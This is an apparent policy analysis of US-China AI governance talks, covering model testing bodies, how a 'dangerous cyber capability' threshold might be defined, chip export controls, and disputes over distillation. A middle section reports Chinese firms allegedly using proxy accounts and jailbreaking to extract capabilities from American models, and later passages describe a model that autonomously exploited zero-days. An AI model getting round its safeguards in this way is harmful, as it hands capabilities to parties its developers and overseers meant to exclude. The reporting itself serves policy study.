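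The political decision belongs to Trump and Xi, so none of these bodies can supply it alone.

The US would find it easier than China to design a common test for AI models, but harder to enforce it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but they are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop any of these companies from releasing a model. In China, a company needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to offer a generative AI service to the public. But the CAC's main work is controlling online information and data, and no Chinese agency specializes in assessing how people could misuse a frontier model.

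CnAISDA, which can look like China's answer to CAISI, is a network of institutions and not an agency. Its founders unveiled it in February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris, with backing from the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a leading AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University. Members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Tsinghua governance institute, the government-linked research academy CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. An American official who wanted to compare test results would have to choose a member to work with. The Beijing academy would be a difficult choice because it has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since 2025.

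Some Chinese laboratories are clearly able to test AI models for extreme risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled Anthropic's, according to Singer. But Asia Society finds that Chinese evaluators have not worked as closely with the country's AI companies as CAISI has with American ones, and that they do not appear to have the ties to security ministries that would let them test models under classified conditions.

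### Secret tests and a change of directors

President Trump issued an executive order on June 2, 2026, to bring American testers and security agencies closer together. According to Asia Society, national-security agencies work with CAISI to design a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can find software flaws, write attacks that exploit them, and damage critical infrastructure. The benchmark determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages their developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, so that agencies can judge whether a model would make attacks easier or defense harder.

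The review is voluntary for developers. Many in the industry dislike secret testing, and some policymakers fear that the review will still turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down. Asia Society also objects that a process centered on hacking could miss biological risks or models that escape control. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office had a major part in drafting the order, wants to lead on frontier models. The NSA has more influence and expertise, and is likely to insist on a large role.

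The order gives the US government its own way to find out what a new American model can do, which an American negotiator would need before making any promises about such models in talks with China. But the order keeps the benchmark secret, so the negotiator could not show it to the Chinese delegation.

CAISI has had an unsettled year. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while agencies carried out the order. The pause was apparently short or partial, since CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute later published their assessment of Kimi K3.

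Such assessments make CAISI useful to American officials but an awkward partner for Chinese officials, whose companies' products it grades. A Chinese laboratory looking for a steady American counterpart would also have seen CAISI's director change within weeks.

### What Bessent and He Lifeng can deliver

He Lifeng and Scott Bessent head the AI Dialogue in their role as leaders of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

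Bessent can deliver meetings, agreed wording and quick access to Trump. His staff is small, so he depends on other departments for nearly everything else. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and the NSA to the Pentagon. If Bessent promised that every American frontier model would be tested before release, he would be relying on companies to volunteer.

He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member, oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the United States, and has allies in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). Other leaders oversee most of the institutions that matter for AI. Ding Xuexiang, who outranks him, oversees science and technology policy and, formally, the NDRC. Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace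 Administration of China. The armed forces follow AI through their own channels. A promise from He Lifeng about testing would bind Chinese developers only if these other leaders, or Xi, made the agencies carry it out.

In July 2026, according to Quartz, Reuters cited anonymous sources as saying that Beijing wanted technical engagement instead of political talks and would spend about a month deciding which ministries to send. That would reverse the positions in Geneva, where the Americans had wanted to talk about technical risks and the Chinese had turned to trade policy. "Technical" could mean anything from discussing definitions to asking to test American models.

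The officials named at the New York session on September 20 were all economic or trade officials. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* adds Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, to Bessent, Greer and He. Other officials were present, and Li said a working group would continue the next day, so specialists may have taken part without publicity. The session went better than Geneva in one respect, since Greer said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, even though trade officials were leading it.

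The roster for November is even less clear. News accounts of the Shenzhen summit, such as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mention delegations but no technical staff. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for November 27, after several rounds of online and in-person contact about the agenda and who should attend. On November 24, five days after the summit, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. Both articles make it less likely that the leaders' meeting was the promised exchange, but there is no official record of the separate session, so it may not have taken place.

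China's Foreign Ministry may not have accepted that trade officials lead the talks. A few days after the Washington summit, its spokesman called them an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak, which is similar to how the ministry had described the Geneva meeting it led. Who will staff the incident channel is also an open question, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

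### An example: agreeing on "dangerous cyber capability"

Suppose an American and a Chinese team are negotiating a one-sentence commitment that each government will ensure any model with "dangerous cyber capability" is tested before release. They must first agree on what "dangerous cyber capability" means.

Translation is the first difficulty. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), American and Chinese experts noted that the Chinese word 安全 can mean both "safety" and "security" and does not match what Americans mean by "AI security". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also responsible for public opinion, so a Chinese official might count political rumors among the dangers of a model operating online without human control. To resolve such differences, the talks need good interpreters and a policy official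 from each side who knows the other's rules, none of whom needs a security clearance. Without them, the two teams could sign matching texts that cover different things.

Next the teams must decide which ability they mean. Finding a flaw, turning it into a working attack and taking over a whole network are separate abilities, and a model may be good at one but poor at another. The teams need evaluators for this, perhaps from CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, because trade officials working alone would probably settle for "capable of serious attacks", which could describe most frontier models or none. The evaluators could work from public material such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. It covers the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and includes a system for grading risks.

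Suppose the evaluators choose to measure working attacks. They take 100 publicly known flaws, install the affected programs on computers cut off from the internet and count how many of the flaws the model exploits. They still have to settle how many attempts it gets, which tools it may use and whether its safeguards are on. A model that refuses to help with hacking would score close to zero with its safeguards on, however skilled it was. Engineers can settle all this without secret information, but they need the developer's permission to switch the safeguards off. The two countries would not have to use the same test. The experts in the National Committee's dialogue thought interoperable methods, whose results can be compared, were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards.

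The hardest step is deciding how high a score is dangerous. One engineer proposes 50 attacks out of 100. Whether 50 is the right number depends on what hospitals, banks and power grids can withstand, and on what human hackers can already do without AI. The NSA and China's Ministry of State Security employ the people who know most about this. An American delegate with a clearance might know the secret American threshold but could not reveal it, while one without a clearance might propose a number that American agencies knew to be wrong. The Chinese engineers have weak ties to the security ministries, so they might have nobody to ask. The teams could agree on a rougher public threshold, above which the governments would consult each other, and let each government keep a stricter one secret. A negotiator without a clearance could defend that compromise, but it would not show either side when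 the other was truly alarmed.

They would then want to test the definition on real models. CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models and test them without permission. The Chinese team could test the leading American models only through an interface the developer controls, with the safeguards on, unless the developer gave it special access. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, and Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily take this as pressure to hand over American technology. If the Americans refused that access, the Chinese team would have to accept American scores without checking them.

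Finally, somebody must act when a model crosses the line. CAC could refuse to clear a Chinese service, though that would not recall weights already online. The American team could not promise a delay, because the June order is voluntary. The Commerce Department has some power over how companies offer their models. Asia Society reports that the department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because it feared they might get around the model's safeguards. But the department would need a decision from national leaders to use that power regularly, and CAC would need one to make hacking skill a ground for refusal.

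A dozen capable engineers could probably agree on the vocabulary, the skill and the test in a few weeks, but not on the threshold, the access or the consequences, because their governments would have to give them secrets and powers that neither seems ready to share. That makes hacking a hard subject to start with. Asia Society suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be easier, since neither government wants those abilities to spread to anyone else and the NNSA already has staff who test for some of them.

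### What unofficial talks have achieved

Much of the expertise missing from the official talks is available in unofficial, or Track 2, dialogues. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one of the longest of these on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman drew on seven years of such meetings to discuss AI-enabled cyber and biological risks and the prospects for official talks. Another group met in Thailand the same week as the official Geneva session, and DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the Thailand exchange as the deeper of the two.

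The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring scientists together. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua dean, have signed their statements alongside Western researchers. The statement from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing sets out "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. Neither government has adopted this red line, which doesn't define "serious" but comes closer to defining dangerous cyber capability than anything the two governments have issued together.

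Asia Society calls Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, the most active Track 2 link between American and Chinese safety researchers. In July 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. An official team could use it as a starting point instead of negotiating every term from scratch.

Track 2 delegates are not always specialists in frontier models. The National Committee's dialogue in October 2025 covered the whole digital economy, and its Chinese delegation included a green finance official, the executive secretary of the semiconductor industry association and the dean of an institute for World Trade Organization studies. The two delegations still agreed on some specific proposals, including a ban on cyberattacks against each other's AI data centers and critical infrastructure, and official talks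 on testing methods. A year later, Bessent told the same committee that he expected the two governments to exchange testing practices. The committee's work may have influenced him, but Singer and others had made similar proposals in the meantime.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, joined several Track 2 meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Sacks told KPBS that participants could be more candid there because they did not need to reach a public consensus. Their ideas still need an official willing to take them up. Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged in these dialogues than its predecessors. Asia Society says that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even when both attended the same international meetings.

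Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, gives Track 2 the most credit. He told KPBS that the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject. The timing fits his claim, because experts had been discussing AI and national security for years before the statement in November 2024. The claim is also plausible because the Biden administration had already used Track 2 to prepare for the return of military talks.

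But that was a different negotiation, and no official from either government appears to have traced the Lima sentence to an unofficial draft. Shanahan took part in the meetings he credits, which gives him inside knowledge but also a reason to rate them highly. Officials were thinking about the subject in any case. When reporters asked before the Geneva talks whether nuclear weapons would have priority, American officials did not rule it out. The Los Angeles Times quoted Sullivan describing the Lima accord as "a breaking of the seal", but he did not mention unofficial talks in the remarks it published. Track 2 probably made the statement easier to reach by showing each side that the other could accept the principle, but the evidence does not show that the two presidents needed it to agree.

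### Should company engineers join?

The people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Singer wants the US government to work closely with these developers, partly so that its negotiators do not accidentally give away trade secrets or sensitive information. A diplomat may not realize that answering a harmless-sounding question about a test would reveal how a model's safeguards work. The National Committee's experts went further, warning against "government-only dialogues" and proposing a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts.

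Companies also have a great deal to gain or lose from the result. In the test with 100 flaws, an engineer whose company's newest model can exploit 55 has a reason to argue for a threshold of 60. An engineer from a company that sells access to closed models might prefer strict rules for open weights, and an engineer from a Chinese competitor that publishes its weights would have the opposite interest. None of them would need to lie, because respectable technical arguments exist for many different thresholds.

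The companies' relations with the other government make this worse. American engineers could sit across the table from firms that their employers have accused in the dispute over distillation. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the American companies' call for a slowdown as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times. Officials in Beijing already suspect that American laboratories are becoming part of the national-security state, and including the laboratories' engineers in an official delegation would strengthen that suspicion. Washington is also sensitive about the companies, as Burns found at CAISI.

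Excluding the companies would be worse, since neither government can build or interpret a good test without them. The NNSA has found a workable division of labor. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. The NNSA and Anthropic also built software that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic supplied the models and engineering skill, while the government kept its secrets and assessed the danger itself.

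The AI Dialogue could work in a similar way. Engineers from several competing companies in each country could help design tests and check them for mistakes, and would have to declare what their employers stood to gain. Officials would set the thresholds without the engineers in the room. CAISI could manage this on the American side if its leadership stayed long enough. Beijing would first have to choose an institution for the job and give its testers access to the security ministries.

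## Why does each side suspect the other?

Washington's best-documented complaint is about distillation, a dispute that would make it awkward to seat American and Chinese engineers together. American officials also say that Chinese companies get around export controls, and some suspect Beijing of claiming to be weak to win concessions. Chinese officials suspect that the United States talks about safety to keep its lead. Both governments have evidence for much of what they say about the other's conduct, but less for what they infer about its intentions.

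### Copied models

American officials say Chinese companies use false accounts to copy abilities that American companies paid to develop, then publish the results as open-weight models without the original safeguards. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the charge official in a memo on April 23, 2026. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to extract capabilities from American models, according to Asia Times, which quoted the memo. The Los Angeles Times noted that he did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill to list the responsible companies publicly and authorize sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

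On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA went further. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI models.

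The agencies listed the models that each company had allegedly copied, but their section on attribution contains no account records or traffic samples. Anthropic had published more detail in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The company matched internet addresses and the data attached to each request, which in DeepSeek's case led to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

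Anthropic competes with these companies and favors export controls, so it has reasons to make the campaigns look large. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board.

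It is harder to establish how much the copying helped. Toner thought it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, since distillation cannot reproduce a whole model and mostly supplies data for some stages of training. A few billion tokens are a small share of the trillions of words that frontier companies train on, but they may still matter a great deal because developers use such data late in training, when a model learns to work through hard problems. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model that has learned from good solutions can solve more of its practice problems, and so learns from harder ones. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" but that the company could not measure them precisely.

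The phrase "critical core" therefore goes beyond the public evidence. The agencies inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release them until August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of its V3 model. Still, readers have to take most of the advisory on trust, and this error makes that harder.

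China's government has called the accusation groundless. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that Washington turned a technical dispute into coordinated policy because it was uneasy about Chinese progress, especially in open models. Distillation is also common practice in the United States. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

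None of this explains the false accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory could not have signed up honestly, and a flat denial is hard to believe. China's better defense is that Toner describes the conduct as a breach of the American companies' terms of service, which the Chinese government never promised to enforce. Distillation is therefore good evidence of what Chinese companies will do to catch up, but weak evidence of whether Beijing would keep its own promises.

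### Smuggled chips and rented ones

American officials also complain that Chinese buyers obtain technology that US law denies them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has won some large penalties. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records that the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment through its Korean subsidiary to a blacklisted Chinese company. In 2025 the software company Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly passed chip design technology to blacklisted supercomputer developers. Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, faces unresolved allegations that it diverted chips to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026).

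The settled cases prove that restricted technology gets past the controls, but not that Beijing organized this. The companies that paid the penalties were the sellers.

Renting chips is a different matter, because for years it looked legal. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not spell out whether this covered a data center in Malaysia that rented computing time to a Chinese customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. BIS now says the 2023 rule had prohibited such rentals all along. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a surprise to everyone concerned. A Chinese company that rented American chips in 2025 could reasonably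 have thought it was obeying American law. Its conduct gives Washington grounds to expect that Chinese companies will use any gap in a rule's wording, which is a reason to draft AI security norms carefully, but it is not evidence of cheating.

### Is China pleading weakness?

Some Americans worry less about theft than about being outbargained. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and gets easier terms. Many in Washington think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. Chinese officials also say they are not racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expressed the resulting suspicion by asking whether this is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere."

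China's weakness is mostly real. Chinese developers have far fewer chips and far less money than American ones. Sheehan compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for leading Chinese companies that have gone public. A secret program big enough to overtake the Americans would need chips that China lacks. Daniel Remler, who attended the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI but accepts that it is behind. He says some leaders of Chinese laboratories fear they may never catch up.

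If China says it is behind in AI, the claim can be both true and a bargaining tactic, because a government that is behind gains from any rule that binds only the country that is ahead. American negotiators would learn more from the terms of a Chinese proposal than from arguing about how far behind China is.

### Safety as a trap

To Beijing, the United States denies China the chips it needs, blacklists its companies, and then proposes limits that would make the resulting gap permanent. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". Americans have given them reasons to think so. The Straits Times reported that on September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that called for slowing AI down for safety and also warned that it would be very dangerous, for Americans and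 everyone else, if China took the lead. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up.

A limit on AI capability can favor either country, depending on its form. Suppose American models score 95 on some capability scale and Chinese models score 85. A freeze at current levels would keep the Americans ten points ahead permanently. A cap at 100 would soon stop the Americans and let the Chinese catch up. Each side therefore has reason to fear one kind of limit but not the other. Chinese officials who hear "slow down" seem to think of the freeze, while Trump was apparently thinking of something closer to the cap in September, when he said that China wanted to stop American progress.

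China's suspicion rests mainly on the US chip controls, which Washington says are for national security. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed one of them. The bureau had presumed it would refuse sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but not the newest, and it began to judge applications case by case. Buyers must follow export compliance procedures, and the chips must pass independent tests in the United States.

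Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives the Chinese view of these terms. The US government takes a share of the revenue, and routing the chips through American testing raises fears of tampering and backdoors. Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, for up to 75,000 chips each, but by late May Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said this was because China preferred to develop its own. In November, Bessent still spoke of a "paucity" of orders, according to Mint. Fudan's analysts blame the American conditions. Both explanations fit the facts, because a government that wants a domestic chip industry has good reason to dislike foreign chips that come with such conditions.

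The two sides also dispute the Entity List, which BIS extended in September 2025 to any company at least half owned by listed companies, to close what it called a significant loophole. It then suspended this Affiliates Rule, most recently until January 10, 2027. According to *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the United States did so in exchange for China suspending its own restrictions on rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. Officials on each side can fairly ask how vital the other's security measures are if it will trade them away.

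### Two restrictions in 2026

On June 12, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The Commerce Department had just used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Anthropic cut off everyone to make sure it complied. The government lifted the order on June 30, as Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records.

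The order is poor evidence of hostility toward China in particular, because it applied equally to the British and the Japanese, and Chinese companies had no lawful access to lose. They may have had unlawful access, since the September advisory lists Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot distilled to train Kimi K3. That supports Washington's worry about who was using it. But the order also showed every foreign government that American officials could withdraw a model worldwide in one evening, which gave Chinese officials who want self-reliance in AI a very strong argument.

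The November restriction was aimed at China. BIS's November 16 rule on rented computing power requires suppliers to get a license above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which about 760 H200 chips would reach. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review, it was scheduled to be published and take effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen.

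Washington wanted to restrict remote access to chips because a ban on selling a chip to a company achieves little if the company can rent the same chip across the border. BIS said it wanted to treat remote access like physical shipments.

In reply, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the United States had "generalized the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Both ministries said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. The published September commitments on AI do not mention chips, so the complaint must rest on a looser understanding that relations would stay calm.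 Beijing made a similar complaint in May 2025, when BIS issued guidance against Huawei's chips right after trade talks in Geneva.

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Beijing must have noticed that Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had proposed the incident channel in September and was restricting China's access to computing power in November. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* predicted that the dispute would affect the next round of AI talks.

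The timing seems to owe more to American domestic politics than to a plan. The rule followed the allegations about Megaspeed, and members of Congress were accusing the Commerce Department of laxness. WilmerHale takes the unusual credit to the Treasury as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Chen Hong of East China Normal University, speaking to Global Times, also blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". If Chen is right, nobody timed the rule to embarrass Xi. That would reassure Beijing only a little, because Trump's warm words at a summit cannot rule out restrictions that come from disputes within his own government.

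On October 16 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps, and that it exempts technology already released as open source. The Commerce Ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, a reason American officials also give for their controls. The draft is narrower than the American rules and not yet final, but once China has its own controls, it will find it harder to argue that controls on AI exports are illegitimate in themselves.

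### What the leaders' words are worth

A statement is good evidence of a leader's intentions if the leader would lose something by making it falsely, or if the government already acts on it. Trump's remarks about the American lead in AI meet the second condition. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on September 26, according to CBS News. Bessent had said in May that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could "reverse engineer it and leapfrog it." The November rule is consistent with these statements, so Chinese officials have no reason to expect the United States to offer to slow down, and would have good reason to doubt such an offer.

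Xi's repeated call for AI to stay under human control commits no Chinese company to a new test or a delay. It is also consistent with the Foreign Ministry's dismissal of a slowdown as fear-mongering, since a government can want people to stay in charge of AI and still want it quickly. Americans will find no sign in these speeches that Beijing would give something up for safety, and Chinese officials will find no such sign from Washington in Trump's. After Shenzhen, Mint relayed a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulation, but he had also told the APEC summit that he opposed global controls.

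These statements almost rule out trusting an agreement to limit AI development. They matter little for the incident channel, which limits nobody's development, and Trump's bluntness about what he will not do makes the modest things he has agreed to slightly easier to believe.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a problem between states with no authority above them. When one state takes a step to protect itself, its rival cannot be sure that the step is only protective, so it feels less safe and responds in kind. The first state then takes that response as proof that it was right to worry. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defense and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI models that find software flaws come close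 to meeting the second condition, because they can be used for both attack and defense.

Suppose one government turns the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects into a formal four-part proposal. No official has published such a proposal, and the readings below are inferences from the positions each government has taken.

| Part of the proposal | Likely reading in Washington | Likely reading in Beijing |
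|---|---|---|
| Hand over the questions in each side's hacking test | China could use them to train a better hacker | The Americans would learn which attacks China fears most |
| Report the scores of unreleased models | China would learn exactly how far it has to go | Washington would learn how well its chip controls work, and where to tighten them |
| Let the other side's experts run tests on the models | Distillation with official permission | Inspection by the government that blacklists Chinese companies |
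| Agree on a score above which a model counts as dangerous | American laboratories would comply and Chinese ones might not | A pretext for telling Chinese companies to stop publishing weights |

The first American worry has a sound technical basis. A good hacking test consists of many tasks and a program that scores the answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, needs the same two things. Anthropic found that some distillation campaigns used Claude to generate tens of thousands of such tasks. Anyone who receives a hacking test can therefore use it to train a model to hack, as well as to measure how well a model can do so.

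Refusals would then leave the two governments trusting each other less than before, even if both had begun with an honest interest in safety. If the Americans kept their test questions secret, Chinese officials could conclude that the offer had been for show. If the Chinese team asked to test Claude or GPT directly, the Americans could conclude that it had wanted the models all along. A smaller proposal would avoid most of this. Each side could run a published test on a model that anyone can download, then compare results. Without revealing any secrets, they would find out whether their testers measure the same thing.

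The security dilemma explains only part of the suspicion. It describes states that would be content with safety if they could be sure of each other. American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead and that chip controls help them do it, so Chinese officials are right to see the controls as an attempt to keep China behind. American officials are also right to see distillation as an attempt to catch up. Better communication can clear up a misunderstanding about a test or an escaped agent, but it cannot remove a conflict that both governments already understand.

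### Chips for safety

The two sides could deal with a real conflict of interests by trading. In a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would loosen its chip controls and China would commit to safety measures, such as testing models before release or withholding the weights of the most dangerous ones. Beijing does not appear to have proposed this publicly, but it has reason to want it, because computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. Fudan's analysts call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks, and a shipment of chips is much easier to check than a promise to be careful. China may also want some of the safety measures anyway, to keep dangerous models from criminals.

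Many in Washington reject the idea for related reasons. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that policymakers there see AI as a "winner-takes-all race". Anyone who believes that will not sell China better chips, whatever it promises about how it will develop AI. Those who care more about safety object that if the United States can slow down only by as much as it leads, as Amodei argues, then selling chips that narrow the lead also reduces the time available for caution. Anthropic adds that distilling a model on a large scale itself takes advanced chips, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) urges the White House to tackle distillation and chip access together. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats, who won November's midterm elections, are signaling that they will press for stricter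 chip controls when the new Congress meets in January.

The hardest problem with trading chips for testing requirements is that Beijing could drop the requirements a year later, but Washington could not take back chips that had already arrived in China. The deal in which Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its rare earth restrictions avoids this problem, because either government can reinstate what it suspended.

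Rented computing power would fit that pattern better than chips sold outright. The November rule created a licensing system for it, so the United States could in principle let Chinese companies rent more capacity in Malaysia or Singapore as long as China kept its safety commitments, and revoke the licenses if it did not. The power to revoke them would reassure Washington but worry Beijing. Fudan's analysts doubt that China will build critical infrastructure on foreign supply that it regards as unstable or beyond its control, and American officials could cut off these data centers.

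## Can governments limit models they also want as cyber weapons?

American and Chinese worries overlap most on hacking, so a bargain over chips would probably have to cover it. But the two governments also hack each other, and their spy agencies can use the same capabilities that make a model dangerous in a criminal's hands.

### One skill, two uses

Large programs nearly always contain flaws that nobody has noticed. Security engineers call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it and so has had zero days to fix it. A defender who finds one reports it, the maker writes a patch to fix it, and users install the patch. An attacker who finds the same flaw keeps it secret and writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never intended.

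A model that gets better at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders also have to get the flaws patched. If 1,000 hospitals run the same program, all 1,000 need to install the patch, which can take months, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't. On the other hand, defenders usually have the program's source code and can search it before the program goes on sale. A better model therefore favors whoever uses it first, and it favors defenders only if they can patch flaws about as quickly as they find them.

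A spy agency can also keep the flaw and use it. The NSA did this for years with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploit. In May, hackers used it against computers whose owners had not installed the patch, and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The US government blamed North Korea.

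American agencies use a formal review to decide case by case whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. A powerful model could add many flaws to an agency's secret stock, but the other side's engineers can use a similar model to find and patch the same flaws, so the stock would lose its value sooner.

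### Mythos and its successors

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. The model was built for general use, yet it had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser on its own, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as "differential access". This was meant to let the companies fix their widely used software before anyone else had a comparable tool.

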